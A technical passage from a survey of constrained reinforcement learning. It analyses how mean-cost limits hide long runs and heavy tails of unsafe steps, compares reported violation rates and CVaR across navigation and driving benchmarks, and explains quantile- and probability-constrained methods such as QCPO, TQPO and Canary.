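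### Long runs of unsafe steps

Summing an episode's cost also discards the order of its unsafe steps. A robot that clips the edges of hazards 25 times has the same episode cost as one that stays inside a hazard for 25 steps in a row. If the harm is overheating, the uninterrupted stay could be much worse. Even a limit on every episode's total cost would allow both episodes or neither.

Eckel and colleagues give an example of two paths with similar total costs whose longest runs of unsafe steps are 8 and 3. They argue that long runs of violations are more harmful than occasional ones and less useful for learning, because brief crossings help the agent learn where the safe boundary is.

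To calculate expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC), researchers divide the longest unsafe run in each episode by the episode's length. They then take the highest value from each round of training and average these values over the rounds. To focus on the most serious cases, they can average only the worst rounds.

On a small navigation task, CPO and the CVaR-limiting method WCSAC both incurred costs on 11% of steps during training, so they were equally safe by total cost. But WCSAC's longest violations lasted far longer. In the last third of training, EMCC, which measures the length of the longest violations, was 0.50 for WCSAC and 0.20 for CPO.

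Some of the other comparisons are less reliable, because the highest value in a round tends to increase with the number of episodes. On the PointCircle1 task, a Lagrangian method with 20 episodes per round had an EMCC of 0.77 in the middle third of training, compared with 0.26 for SAC-Lagrangian, which had one episode per round. Some of that difference may come from taking the maximum of 20 values instead of one. This effect cannot explain why CPO scored lower than WCSAC, because CPO used 10 episodes per round to WCSAC's one, which would tend to raise CPO's score.

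EMCC measures safety during training but does not change the updates, and Eckel and colleagues leave an objective based on it to future work. A limit on consecutive unsafe steps would need a separate limit on the total number of unsafe steps. A robot that alternated between safe and unsafe steps for 1,000 steps would never take two unsafe steps in a row, but its episode cost would be 500.

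## Measured violation rates and tail costs

Experiments with trained policies show both frequent small overruns and rare large ones, but many published results don't separate weaknesses in the limit from failures of training. Some policies meet the limit on mean cost and still exceed the budget in many episodes, or by a large amount in a few. Others never meet the limit, so their high-cost episodes are at least partly due to failed training.

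### Frequent overruns with the mean at the budget

Jung and colleagues measured violation probability in three navigation tasks with a cost budget of 15. A robot earns reward by reaching one goal after another in an episode of up to 1,000 steps. It incurs a cost of 1 whenever it touches something else, such as a hazard, the wrong button or, in the hardest task, a moving object.

Ten PPO-Lagrangian training runs, each with a different random seed, produced ten separate policies. The mean cost stayed around 15, yet about 35% of episodes cost more than that. PPO-Lagrangian also had the highest average return of the methods compared on these tasks, and its mean cost was close to the limit, so training had largely met its objectives.

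A violation rate of 35% is close to the 37% expected from an exponential distribution whose mean equals the budget. If the mean cost was exactly the budget of 15, the violating episodes cost at most 15/0.35 ≈ 43 on average, just under three times the budget. The worst tenth of all episodes could still have averaged up to about 112. The other 25% that violated the budget cost more than 15 each, so they contribute at least 3.75 to the mean and leave at most 11.25 for the worst tenth.

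*Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) reports an even higher rate, with about half of the episodes exceeding the budget of 25 under PPO-Lagrangian, SAC-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian. TRPO-Lagrangian adds a multiplier to Trust Region Policy Optimization, the predecessor of PPO. Each final policy ran for 100 episodes on PointGoal1 and on CarGoal1, a similar task with a car-like robot.

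This is weaker evidence about policies that meet the limit. The paper treats the three final policies as compliant because their median cost was below 25, but the constraint applies to the mean, which a few very costly episodes can raise well above the median. During training, PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian kept their average cost within the limit, but SAC-Lagrangian often exceeded it.

### Rare, severe overruns with the mean below the budget

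Yang and colleagues found the opposite pattern in a task where a robot drives past a hazard to a goal. The hazard and the goal are fixed, but the robot's starting position varies. The budget was 15. For each algorithm, they trained three policies for 3 million steps each, ran each policy 100 times and pooled the 300 episodes.

| Algorithm | Mean cost | Mean of worst half | Mean of worst tenth | Worst tenth's share of all cost |
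|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, no cost limit | 21.7 | 42.8 | 56.5 | 26% |
| CPO | 16.3 | 32.5 | 58.3 | 36% |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 14.3 | 28.6 | 141.8 | 99% |

The last column can be calculated from the others. Under SAC-Lagrangian, the 300 episodes had a total cost of 300 × 14.3 = 4,290, and the worst 30 accounted for 30 × 141.8 = 4,254, or 99% of it. The other 270 episodes had a combined cost of about 36. Even allowing for rounding, at most three of them could have exceeded the budget, so at most 33 of the 300 episodes (11%) did. The worst 30 had an average cost of more than nine times the budget.

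CPO's mean cost of 16.3 slightly exceeded the limit, so its high-cost episodes don't show what can happen when the limit is satisfied. But the worst tenth of its episodes had less than half the cost of SAC-Lagrangian's worst tenth, even though SAC-Lagrangian met the limit on mean cost.

SAC-Lagrangian also had a worse tail than ordinary SAC, which ignored cost. Adding the limit lowered the mean cost from 21.7 to 14.3 but raised the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes from 56.5 to 141.8. Yang and colleagues observed that, early in training, the robot sometimes could not leave the hazard after entering it. A policy that still got stuck from a few starting positions would produce such a tail, though they did not test this explanation.

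The pooled mean cost of 14.3 does not show that each of the three SAC-Lagrangian policies met the limit. All 30 of the worst episodes could have come from one policy, which would then have had a mean of about 43, far over the limit, while the other two incurred almost no cost.

A maze experiment avoids this uncertainty because the cost of each path is known. In *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025) trained agents with a cost budget of 5 to cross a grid. The short path costs 2 without a guard and 20 with one, but the agent cannot observe the guard. The long path always costs 4 and earns less reward because it takes more steps.

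| Chance of a guard | Mean cost of short path | Cost of long path | Violations on short path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 20 = 3.8 | 4 | 10% |
| 15% | 0.85 × 2 + 0.15 × 20 = 4.7 | 4 | 15% |

SAC-Lagrangian learned to take the short path with all ten seeds at both guard probabilities. Its mean cost was within the budget, but at least one episode in ten cost four times the budget. With a 10% chance of a guard, lowering the limit to 3.9 would make the problem worse by ruling out the long path while still allowing the short one. McCarthy and colleagues added costs that create this conflict to an existing maze, so the result shows that the problem can occur in training but not how common it is elsewhere.

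### Tail costs on standard navigation tasks

The broadest comparison so far is Tetteh and Fleming's *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*. They tested five algorithms that limit expected cost, using a budget of 25, on three Safety-Gymnasium tasks: PointGoal1, the harder PointGoal2, and PointButton1, in which the robot must press the correct button while avoiding obstacles. Besides the algorithms already described, they included FOCOPS, which, like CPO, limits how far each update can change the policy.

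Each final policy ran for 100 episodes, with a new layout in each. The table gives averages over training runs.

| Algorithm | Task | Runs | Return | Mean cost | CVaR at 0.1 | CVaR as a multiple of the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | PointGoal1 | 3 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 | 5.6 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | PointGoal1 | 3 | 25.7 | 47 | 110 | 4.4 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | PointGoal1 | 3 | 25.4 | 48 | 116 | 4.6 |
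| FOCOPS | PointGoal1 | 3 | 25.4 | 52 | 134 | 5.4 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | PointGoal1 | 4 | 10.2 | 55 | 229 | 9.2 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | PointGoal2 | 1 | 0.0 | 51 | 455 | 18.2 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | PointGoal2 | 3 | 7.9 | 87 | 350 | 14.0 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | PointButton1 | 2 | 5.2 | 79 | 353 | 14.1 |
| FOCOPS | PointButton1 | 3 | 11.1 | 86 | 246 | 9.8 |

The average cost of the worst tenth of episodes (CVaR) was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. But only CPO on PointGoal1 had a mean cost within the budget. The other eight means were about two to three and a half times the budget, which partly explains their high tail costs. On PointGoal1, for example, TRPO-Lagrangian's CVaR was 110, or 2.3 times its mean. A policy with the same ratio and a mean equal to the budget of 25 would have a CVaR of about 59, which is little more than half the measured value but still more than twice the budget.

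CPO's return of 2.9 was about a ninth of what the three best algorithms achieved on the same task, so its policies made little progress towards the goals. These policies had a low mean cost and a heavy tail, but they performed poorly, whereas the policies that Jung and colleagues measured had high returns.

The ratio of CVaR to the mean separates the shape of the tail from the overall level of cost. At α = 0.1, this ratio cannot exceed 10. In a second set of experiments, Tetteh and Fleming compared SAC-Lagrangian across four navigation tasks, with three runs on each.

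| Task | Mean cost | CVaR at 0.1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointButton1 | 45 | 245 | 5.4 |
| CarButton1 | 49 | 331 | 6.8 |
| PointGoal2 | 55 | 475 | 8.6 |
| PointPush1 | 8 | 76 | 9.5 |

Only on PointPush1, where the robot has to push a box to a goal, was the mean within the budget. There it was less than a third of the budget, but the worst tenth of episodes averaged three times the budget and accounted for about 95% of all cost. Again the policies achieved almost nothing, with an average return of about zero. (Tetteh and Fleming also give a ratio of 10.2 for another algorithm, which is above the ceiling only because of rounding.)

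### Tasks where the tail stayed within the budget

A policy that meets the mean limit can also have a safe tail. Tetteh and Fleming also tested four running tasks in which a simulated robot incurs a cost of 1 for every step above a speed limit. In two of them, Ant and Walker2d, every SAC-Lagrangian policy was tail-safe, meaning its CVaR at 0.1 was at most 25. On Ant, SAC-Lagrangian had a mean cost of 2.9, a CVaR of 6.1, and a higher average return than the other two algorithms in the comparison.

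On Walker2d, the mean cost was 1.6, which guarantees an average CVaR of at most 16. This mean is low enough for Markov's inequality to give useful protection. These policies were safe because they left most of the budget unused, which the constraint did not require.

SAC-Lagrangian failed on the other two running tasks, but mostly in a different way from the navigation tasks. Its mean cost was 70 on Hopper and 308 on HalfCheetah, with ratios of only 1.4 and 1.9, so high costs were common and the failure was visible in the mean. Under one HalfCheetah policy, 85 of 200 episodes had costs above 250, ten times the budget, compared with only 6 of 200 under a PointButton1 policy.

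### Violation rates in individual training runs

An average over several policies can hide which of them met the limit. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, give results for each training run. The study tests whether a model that scores images can make driving safer, with ordinary PPO-Lagrangian as a baseline. In MetaDrive, a driving simulator, the harder levels have denser traffic and larger maps. In the Bullet Safety-Gym task, a car must reach a goal among puddles and a moving obstacle. The cost budget was 25 throughout.

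| Task | Runs | Episodes per run | Mean cost | Episodes over 25 | Episodes over 100 | Range of violation rates between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive Easy | 3 | 50 | 81 | 18% | 14% | 12–26% |
| MetaDrive Medium | 5 | 50 | 176 | 33% | 26% | 8–44% |
| MetaDrive Hard | 10 | 50 | 150 | 39% | 32% | 16–72% |
| Bullet Safety-Gym | 6 | 200 | 36 | 21% | 13% | 18–25% |

Of the 24 runs, 23 exceeded the limit on mean cost, and most of their violations were severe. In MetaDrive, about four in five of the episodes that exceeded the budget had a cost more than four times the budget.

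The exception was a run on the Medium level with a mean cost of 17. Four of its 50 episodes exceeded the budget, and three of those had costs above 100, together making up over a third of the run's total of 850. This policy met the limit and still had severe violations, but its violation rate of 8% was the lowest of all 24 runs. Failing to meet the mean limit was therefore the larger problem in this study.

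McCarthy and colleagues also found that SAC-Lagrangian exceeded the limit on shortened versions of two navigation tasks. Episodes lasted 400 steps and the budget was 10, so the usual 2.5% of steps could be unsafe. They trained ten policies on each task for 5 million steps and ran each policy for 100 episodes.

| Task | Mean cost | CVaR at 0.5 | CVaR at 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 15.5 | 25.4 | 31.0 |
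| PointButton1 | 19.7 | 29.4 | 36.1 |

The worst quarter of episodes had an average cost more than three times the budget but only about twice the mean, where the maximum possible was four times the mean. These tails look milder than those in Tetteh and Fleming's navigation results partly because the worst quarter of episodes includes more ordinary ones than the worst tenth, which those results used.

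Costs varied even less in a building-control task, where each episode represented a month and the cost depended on how well the agent kept a building at a comfortable temperature. SAC-Lagrangian's mean cost was 773 against a budget of 720, and the worst 5% of episodes averaged 861, only 11% above the mean. Chemingui and colleagues also report Lagrangian baselines that stayed above their cost limits, so mean costs above the limit are common in recent comparisons.

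### How reliable the figures are

Most of these results come from a few training runs, and one entry in the nine-row comparison comes from a single run. This matters because violation rates can vary widely between runs that differ only in their random seed, from 16% to 72% on the MetaDrive Hard driving task. When Tetteh and Fleming retrained a PPO-Lagrangian variant with the same settings, the share of episodes that cost more than 100 changed by 7 to 8 percentage points on each level.

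Averages over runs can make a method look safer than some of its policies are. On Ant, PPO-Lagrangian's average CVaR at 0.1 was 15, within the budget of 25, but at least one of its three policies exceeded the budget by this measure.

Estimates from few test episodes are also imprecise. With 100 episodes, CVaR at 0.1 is the average of the ten highest costs, so adding 500 to one of them raises the estimate by 50. In the MetaDrive run that met the mean limit, four of 50 episodes violated the limit, which gives a standard 95% interval of about 2% to 19% for the true violation rate.

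An evaluation may miss very rare disasters entirely. If one episode in 200 has a cost of 1,000, an evaluation of 100 episodes will include none of them about 61% of the time. When that happens and the other episodes have low costs, the estimate of CVaR at 0.1 will be too low by almost 50.

Even without such extremes, CVaR estimates from small samples tend to be slightly low. When several samples are pooled, the worst tenth can include more episodes from the worse samples, so the average cost of that tenth is at least as high as the average of the separate estimates. Yang and colleagues' pooled figures are therefore not directly comparable with those of Tetteh and Fleming, who calculated CVaR for each run before averaging.

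The way the agent chooses actions during testing can also change the results. Tetteh and Fleming's agent sampled actions from the policy's distribution in training but always took the policy's mean action in testing. In MetaDrive, PPO-Lagrangian's mean cost was 30 to 41 in the final round of training but 81 to 176 in testing. The traffic also changed from random to fixed, so the switch to mean actions may not be the only cause of the increase. On the Bullet task, costs were slightly lower in testing than in training.

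Jung and colleagues instead calculated violation rates from the latest 100 training episodes. Those episodes include the random actions that the training constraint covers. But the policy can change between episodes, so the rate may not describe a single policy.

Differences in training may explain some of the disagreement between studies. Tetteh and Fleming trained their navigation policies for 1 million steps, and on PointGoal1 only CPO met the mean limit. *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* reports results after 10 million steps on the Safety Gym version of that task, with the same cost budget. In those results, CPO missed the limit while PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian met it. Neither study is enough to conclude that one of these algorithms generally controls mean cost better.

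A policy can also have a low cost because it does very little. In the driving study, Tetteh and Fleming tested policies on a race track with seven stages, and none completed a stage in 1,000 episodes. Across six groups of policies, the correlation between mean cost and distance travelled was 0.98. A policy that barely moves can have a low mean cost without having learned to avoid hazards, so readers need to know its return to interpret its cost.

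### What benchmarks of mean cost leave out

Standard benchmark tables omit the information needed to detect these tails. Ji and colleagues report each algorithm's average cost divided by the limit, and mark it as a breach if it is above 1. Yang and colleagues' SAC-Lagrangian policies would score 0.95 and count as compliant, while CPO would score 1.09 and count as a breach. The scores would not show that SAC-Lagrangian's worst tenth of episodes cost more than twice as much as CPO's.

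Some research that aims to control tail costs also reports its main results as means. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) uses CVaR during training, but its main Safety-Gymnasium results give mean episode costs and mark means above 25 as violations. These results therefore don't show whether the method reduced the cost of the worst episodes.

Reporting a mean is appropriate when the claim concerns only the mean, as in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, which estimates expected cost by averaging separate test episodes. But many readers will take a label such as "safe" to mean more than a limit on expected cost.

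Any evaluation that computes a mean episode cost already has the cost of each episode, so researchers could also report each trained policy's violation probability and the average cost of its worst tenth of episodes without running more tests. Only estimates of rarer events would need more episodes.

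## Limits on the probability of exceeding the budget

If the concern is how often episodes go over budget, a designer can limit that frequency directly:

**P(C > d) ≤ ε.**

With d = 25 and ε = 0.1, at most one episode in ten may have a cost above 25. Researchers call this a chance constraint, a probabilistic constraint or an outage constraint. The designer chooses both the cost limit d and the fraction ε of episodes that may exceed it.

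### The same limit as a quantile and as an expected cost

The (1 − ε) quantile of C, which is the same number as VaR at ε, is the lowest cost level x for which P(C ≤ x) ≥ 1 − ε. The probability limit holds exactly when this quantile, q, is at most d:

1. If P(C > d) ≤ ε, then P(C ≤ d) ≥ 1 − ε. The budget d is then one of the levels that qualify, so the lowest of them cannot be above d.
2. If q ≤ d, every episode that costs at most q also costs at most d. P(C ≤ d) is therefore at least P(C ≤ q), which is at least 1 − ε.

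The limit is also an expected-cost constraint on a different cost. Let I be 1 if an episode's cost exceeds d and 0 otherwise. Then

**E[I] = 1 × P(C > d) + 0 × P(C ≤ d) = P(C > d),**

so the constraint is E[I] ≤ ε, with I in place of C and ε in place of d. For the ten-episode policy, the costs of 30, 46 and 110 become 1, the other seven become 0, and the mean is 0.3.

The usual constraint is therefore weak because it averages raw cost. Averaging the indicator cost instead controls the share of episodes that exceed the budget, which is what the designer wanted to limit. Good episodes still offset bad ones, so at ε = 0.1, nine episodes within budget allow one over it. But an episode that costs nothing offsets no more than one that costs 24.

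Much of the theory of mean limits also applies to probability limits, as long as the state includes the cost so far. When the limit binds, the best policy exceeds the budget with probability exactly ε, and it may have to randomise. The robot can follow a cautious policy (cost 0, reward 10) or a fast one (cost 100, reward 20). Under a mean limit of 25, it follows the fast one in a quarter of episodes. The limit P(C > 25) ≤ 0.1 reduces this to a tenth of episodes and lowers the average reward from 12.5 to 11.

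In the guarded maze of McCarthy and colleagues, the short path exceeds the budget whenever a guard is present. With a 10% chance of a guard, a limit of ε = 0.05 would stop the agent from always taking the short path, but the agent could still take it half of the time.

### A sparse signal

Whether an unsafe step takes the total cost above the budget d depends on the cost so far, so the algorithm has to include that cost in the state. It can then assign a separate cost of 1 to the step that takes the total above d, and 0 to every other step.

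Tangri and Calliess describe this signal as extremely sparse. With a budget of 25, an episode with 24 unsafe steps counts as no violation, and an episode with 200 counts as one. If a policy violates the budget in 2% of episodes, about two thirds of batches of 20 episodes contain no violation and so provide no gradient. Even with 100 episodes, the estimate of the violation probability has a standard error of 1.4 percentage points, or 70% of the true value. As training makes the policy safer, there are fewer violations to learn from.

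One way around the problem is to train on a denser signal than the success criterion. In *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints with Reinforcement Learning*, Belzner and Wirsing (2021) require that, with at least a chosen probability, an episode contains no unsafe states. During training they penalise the number of unsafe states, because a count gives more information than whether any occurred. But with a positive budget, such a penalty would again weight every unsafe step equally, no matter how close the episode was to its limit.

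Belzner and Wirsing check the finished policy by counting whole episodes. They treat every possible success rate as equally likely at first and update this belief after each episode. After s safe episodes and v violations, the belief follows a Beta distribution with parameters s + 1 and v + 1. Their confidence that the policy complies is the share of this distribution above the required success rate. Reaching 95% confidence that the violation probability is at most 10% takes 28 episodes without a violation, and a limit of 2% takes 148.

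### Why a quantile needs its own gradient

Most algorithms use a cost critic rather than learning from whole episodes alone. The critic relies on the Bellman equation, in which the expected cost from a state equals the expected cost of the next step plus the expected cost from wherever that step leads. This lets the algorithm estimate how much each action contributes to the expected cost, but the equation does not hold for quantiles.

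Suppose a robot at a junction turns left or right with equal probability. Turning left always adds a cost of 0, and turning right always adds a cost of 100. The mean cost at the junction is 50, the average of the two. The 0.9 quantile is 0 after a left turn and 100 after a right turn. These also average 50, but the 0.9 quantile at the junction is 100, because half of all episodes cost that much.

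Jung and colleagues find an extra cost for each step that makes the expected total cost equal the quantile, so the ordinary policy gradient applies.

The derivation begins with a weighted version of the Bellman equation. The quantile at a state is approximately a weighted average of the step cost plus the quantile at the next state. A transition gets a high weight if the total cost after it is especially likely to land at the current quantile. The weights average 1. If costs after a right turn vary slightly around 100, the left turn has a weight of 0 and the right turn a weight of 2, and the weighted average is about 100, the correct value.

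The additional cost of a step is then

**(weight − 1) × (step cost + quantile at the next state),**

with the future quantile discounted by γ. At the junction, it is 0 for a left turn and about 100 for a right turn. The ordinary costs average 50 and the additional costs average another 50, so their sum has a mean of 100, which is the quantile.

Jung and colleagues bound the error of this approximation when the cost distribution is smooth around the quantile. They also assume deterministic dynamics, where the state and action fully determine the next state. The weights then apply only to actions, which the policy controls. From a fixed starting state, cost varies only through the policy's random choices. This assumption excludes an unobserved guard or an unpredictable pedestrian.

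### Quantile Constrained Policy Optimization

The resulting algorithm, Quantile Constrained Policy Optimization (QCPO), extends PPO. Each round of training has five steps:

1. A quantile critic estimates several quantiles of the future cost from each state, where an ordinary cost critic would estimate only the mean.
2. Two further networks fit a curve to the four highest of these quantiles, to describe the cost tail.
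3. The algorithm uses the curve to calculate the weights and the additional costs. In practice the weights varied too widely, so Jung and colleagues replaced them with a smoothed and capped version.
4. It updates the policy using the reward advantage minus λ times the advantage for the quantile.
5. It adjusts λ, which now sets a price on q − d instead of E[C] − d.

The curve in step 2 is a Weibull distribution, for which the probability that cost exceeds x is exp(−(x/β)^k). The networks learn both β and k for each state. When k = 1, the tail is exponential, and a smaller k makes it heavier. A normal distribution's tail can't be adjusted this way, because its exponent always grows with the square of the distance from the mean.

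There is some evidence that the assumed cost distribution matters. WCSAC, which limits CVaR and assumes normally distributed costs, exceeded its allowed violation probability on a task called DynamicEnv. It met the limit when Jung and colleagues modeled the tail of the costs with a Weibull distribution instead.

QCPO was tested with target violation rates of 0.1 and 0.2 on the navigation tasks where PPO-Lagrangian had violated a budget of 15 in 30% to 35% of episodes. After an initial period, QCPO's violation rate settled around the target on every task. It also reached targets of 0.05 and 0.02 on the two tasks where these were tried, though this seemed to take longer. The limit did not hold early in training, so a robot that learned this way in the real world would exceed the target rate at first.

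QCPO came close to its targets in DynamicEnv and the harder GremlinEnv, even though both tasks violate the theory's assumption of deterministic dynamics. In both, a new goal appears at a random position each time the robot reaches the old one, so the current state and action do not fully determine the next state.

Jung and colleagues consider it an advantage that QCPO's violation probability ends at its target rather than below it, because a policy that leaves some of the allowance unused gives up reward. Maximising reward therefore pushes the violation probability up to ε, just as it pushes the mean cost up to d. Unlike d, however, ε is a limit the designer chose for the probability of violations.

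### Tilted quantile updates

In *Tilted Quantile Gradient Updates for Quantile-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Ruan and Geng (2024) argue that QCPO's additional cost gives a biased estimate of the quantile, and that the bias makes its policies too cautious. Their method, Tilted Quantile Policy Optimization (TQPO), keeps a running estimate of the quantile and moves it part of the way towards the quantile of the costs in each batch. It uses neither the additional cost nor the Weibull curve.

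For the gradient, they treat the quantile as the inverse of the distribution function F, where F(x) = P(C ≤ x). If F is smooth, then

**∇q = −∇F(q) / f(q),**

where f(q) is the probability density of cost at the quantile. The density is hard to estimate, but it is always positive, so it affects only the length of the gradient and not its direction. Li and colleagues leave it out. What remains is the gradient of P(C > q), so to lower the quantile, training makes the episodes that cost more than q less likely. (The formulas as printed attach the penalty to the episodes below q, which would raise the quantile. This looks like a sign error.)

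The update resembles one for the indicator cost, except that the threshold is the current quantile instead of the budget. This reduces the problem of sparse signals because about a fraction ε of the sampled costs lies above the quantile, however safe the policy becomes. The gradient therefore does not vanish when budget violations disappear.

The word "tilted" refers to the update of λ. The usual rule changes λ by η(q − d). The quantile q can be far above d but cannot fall below zero, so λ can rise much faster than it can fall. Suppose d is 15 and an untrained policy has a q of 75. Each update then raises λ by 60η. Once the policy is safe, an update can lower λ by at most 15η, when q is zero. Ten of the early updates would therefore take at least 40 later ones to undo, and the policy would be needlessly cautious in the meantime.

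TQPO therefore uses different rates for raising and lowering λ. Let F_q be the share of recent quantile estimates that are within the budget, and let δ be a small constant:

- When q is at least d, the rate is (F_q + δ) / (1 + δ).
- When q is below d, the rate is (1 − F_q + δ) / (1 + δ).

Early in training F_q is zero, so with δ = 0.1 the algorithm raises λ at a rate of only 0.09 but would lower it at a rate of 1. This slow increase probably weakens the response to violations at the stage when the policy is least safe. The two rates are equal when half of the estimates are within the budget.

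Li and colleagues compared the two algorithms on three tasks from the QCPO experiments, with the same budget of 15 and five training runs for each setting.

| Task | Allowed violations | QCPO violations | QCPO return | TQPO violations | TQPO return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleEnv | 10% | 8% | 8.6 | 11% | 16.1 |
| SimpleEnv | 5% | 3% | 2.1 | 5% | 14.2 |
| DynamicEnv | 10% | 9% | 10.0 | 10% | 14.4 |
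| DynamicEnv | 5% | 3% | 3.5 | 6% | 12.5 |
| GremlinEnv | 10% | 8% | 0.33 | 10% | 0.77 |
| GremlinEnv | 5% | 6% | −1.43 | 7% | −0.66 |

Both methods came within two percentage points of the target in every setting, while PPO-Lagrangian violated the budget in more than 30% of episodes. QCPO ended below its target in five of the six settings, which fits the criticism that it is too cautious. TQPO ended slightly above its target in three of the six, so the paper's claim that TQPO fully meets the safety requirements is slightly too strong.

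Using more of the allowance does not fully explain TQPO's higher returns. On SimpleEnv, TQPO earned 14.2 with 5% violations, while QCPO with the looser target earned 8.6 with 8%. Bias in the quantile estimate also explains only part of the gap. Li and colleagues tested TQPO at the 5% target without the tilted rates it uses to adjust λ. On SimpleEnv, this version earned 10.3, compared with 2.1 for QCPO, so most of the improvement came from the new gradient. On DynamicEnv, it earned 5.3, compared with 3.5 for QCPO and 12.5 for the full method, so most of the improvement came from the tilted rates.

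Violations rose to 8% on both tasks when the rates were fixed at 0.2 for raising λ and 0.8 for lowering it, rather than adapted during training.

### Canary

With a target of 5%, an algorithm can still learn from the one episode in twenty that exceeds the budget. Tangri and Calliess aim at lower targets with the Canary algorithm, which replaces the probability limit with the sufficient condition from Cantelli's inequality. At ε = 0.02, this condition requires the mean cost, μ, to be at least seven standard deviations below the budget. An algorithm can check the condition using only the mean and variance of the cost, and every episode with a nonzero cost contributes to those estimates, not just the rare violations.

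Tangri and Calliess express this advantage as relative variance, which is the variance of an estimate divided by the square of the true value. With N episodes, it grows in proportion to

- 1/(pN) for the indicator cost, where p is the violation probability;
- 1/(εN) for CVaR;
- 1/(fN) for the Cantelli condition, where f is the share of episodes with any cost.

With 100 episodes and ε = 0.02, a CVaR estimate uses about two episodes, while Canary's estimate uses all 100 if every episode incurs some cost. For the 90/10 policy, Canary's estimate would use ten. Its advantage over CVaR would disappear if no more than 2% of episodes incurred a cost. The rates also depend on several technical assumptions about the cost distribution.

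To lower the variance, Canary needs to know how much each step contributes to it. The variance is E[C²] − μ², and Canary splits C² into a sum over steps. If y_t is the cost before step t, and there is no discounting, then

**C² = Σ (c_t² + 2 y_t c_t).**

An episode with three unsafe steps has C² = 9, and the steps contribute 1, 3 and 5. The kth unsafe step contributes 2k − 1, so the first adds 1 and the 25th adds 49, whereas each would add 1 under a limit on the mean. Later steps add more because the episode already contains more unsafe steps. Since Canary's state includes y_t, the policy can choose safer actions as the episode's total rises.

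The update otherwise follows CPO, with two constraints: the Cantelli condition and μ ≤ d. Sometimes no policy in the trust region satisfies both, so Canary chooses among three kinds of update:

- If some policy in the region satisfies both conditions, it maximises reward among those that do.
- If the region contains policies with μ ≤ d but none that also satisfies the Cantelli condition, it ignores reward and comes as close to the condition as it can while keeping μ ≤ d.
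- If even μ ≤ d is out of reach, it reduces the mean cost as far as the region allows.

Tangri and Calliess prove a bound, similar to CPO's, on how far an update of the first kind can overshoot the Cantelli condition. The bound grows to infinity as the discount factor for cost approaches 1. Their experiments set that factor to exactly 1, so the bound provides no guarantee for the results they report. They state that no kind of update guarantees that the probability limit itself is met.

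### How Canary performed

The experiments allowed the agent to exceed its cost budget in up to 2% of episodes. The budget was 150 on the battery-limited EcoAnt task, 100 on a version of PointGoal, and 5.5 on IcyLake, where the agent crosses a four-by-four grid and incurs a cost of 1 for each visit to an icy tile. Each method had 30 training runs.

The CPO baseline used the indicator cost instead of the raw cost, so it limited the violation probability directly. CVaR-CPO is a version of CPO that limits CVaR. The violation rates are averages over the second half of training, so they exclude violations in the first half.

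| Task | Method | Violation rate | Runs within 2% | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EcoAnt | PPO, no limit | 69.4% | 0% | 1,321 |
| | CPO with indicator cost | 3.0% | 0% | 203 |
| | CVaR-CPO | 3.8% | 0% | 123 |
| | Canary | 0.2% | 100% | 81 |
| PointGoal | PPO, no limit | 51.2% | 0% | 69.0 |
| | CPO with indicator cost | 6.0% | 0% | 12.1 |
| | CVaR-CPO | 1.5% | 87% | 6.4 |
| | Canary | 1.1% | 87% | 4.0 |
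| IcyLake | PPO, no limit | 30.8% | 0% | 1.00 |
| | CPO with indicator cost | 4.1% | 7% | 0.96 |
| | CVaR-CPO | 2.0% | 53% | 0.93 |
| | Canary | 1.6% | 87% | 0.67 |

The indicator cost removed most violations. CPO's violation rates were 3% to 6%, compared with 31% to 69% for PPO. But these rates were still 1.5 to 3 times the limit, and almost no run met it. Although the constraint was the right one, CPO had too few violations from which to estimate it well enough to comply.

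Canary had the lowest violation rate on every task, and its rate fluctuated least during the second half of training. Its returns were low, at about 6% of those of PPO without a limit on EcoAnt and PointGoal, though any effective limit of 2% would cause much of that loss.

Comparing Canary with other methods that comply gives a better idea of how much reward it loses by being cautious. On PointGoal, CVaR-CPO complied in the same share of runs and earned a reward of 6.4 against Canary's 4.0, but the standard errors of 2.0 and 0.6 make the difference uncertain. On IcyLake, CVaR-CPO earned 0.93 against 0.67, but only about half of its runs complied. On EcoAnt, no other constrained method complied in more than one run of 30, so the experiment does not show how much reward a less cautious method could earn within the limit. Canary's violation rate there was a tenth of the allowed rate, which suggests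 that it gave up reward unnecessarily.

Tangri and Calliess traced this caution to two sources. On EcoAnt and PointGoal, no run satisfied the Cantelli condition at the end of training. The mean cost was typically five or six standard deviations below the budget, and the condition requires seven. Most of these runs still met the 2% limit, because the inequality allows for cost distributions much worse than the ones that occurred. On IcyLake, 22 of the 30 runs kept costs lower than the condition required, so training also gave up reward it could have earned while still satisfying the condition. In a separate IcyLake test with a range of values for ε, violation rates settled at a quarter to a half of the chosen limit.

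These findings weaken the case for relying on Canary's guarantee. On two of the three tasks, the condition that guarantees the limit did not hold, and the policies were safe because their cost distributions happened to be milder than the worst case. The evidence that Canary works in practice is stronger, since 82 of the 90 runs ended below 2%.

### How far over budget an episode goes

Under a probability limit, an episode with a cost of 26 counts the same as one with a cost of 1,000 when the budget is 25. In PointGoal1, a policy could have a cost of 25 in nine episodes out of ten and 1,000 in the other, and still satisfy P(C > 25) ≤ 0.1. Its mean cost would be 122.5, almost five times the budget, so it would violate the ordinary limit on the mean. A designer could impose both limits, but with d = 25 and ε = 0.1, the worst tenth of episodes could still have an average cost of 250.

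A limit on the probability of exceeding the budget does not restrict how severe each violation is, so the best policy under the limit accepts more severe violations whenever they increase reward. Suppose the robot with a cautious and a fast policy also has a reckless one, which earns a reward of 30 at a cost of 1,000. If one episode in ten may exceed the budget, using the fast policy in those episodes gives an average reward of 11, and using the reckless policy gives 12.

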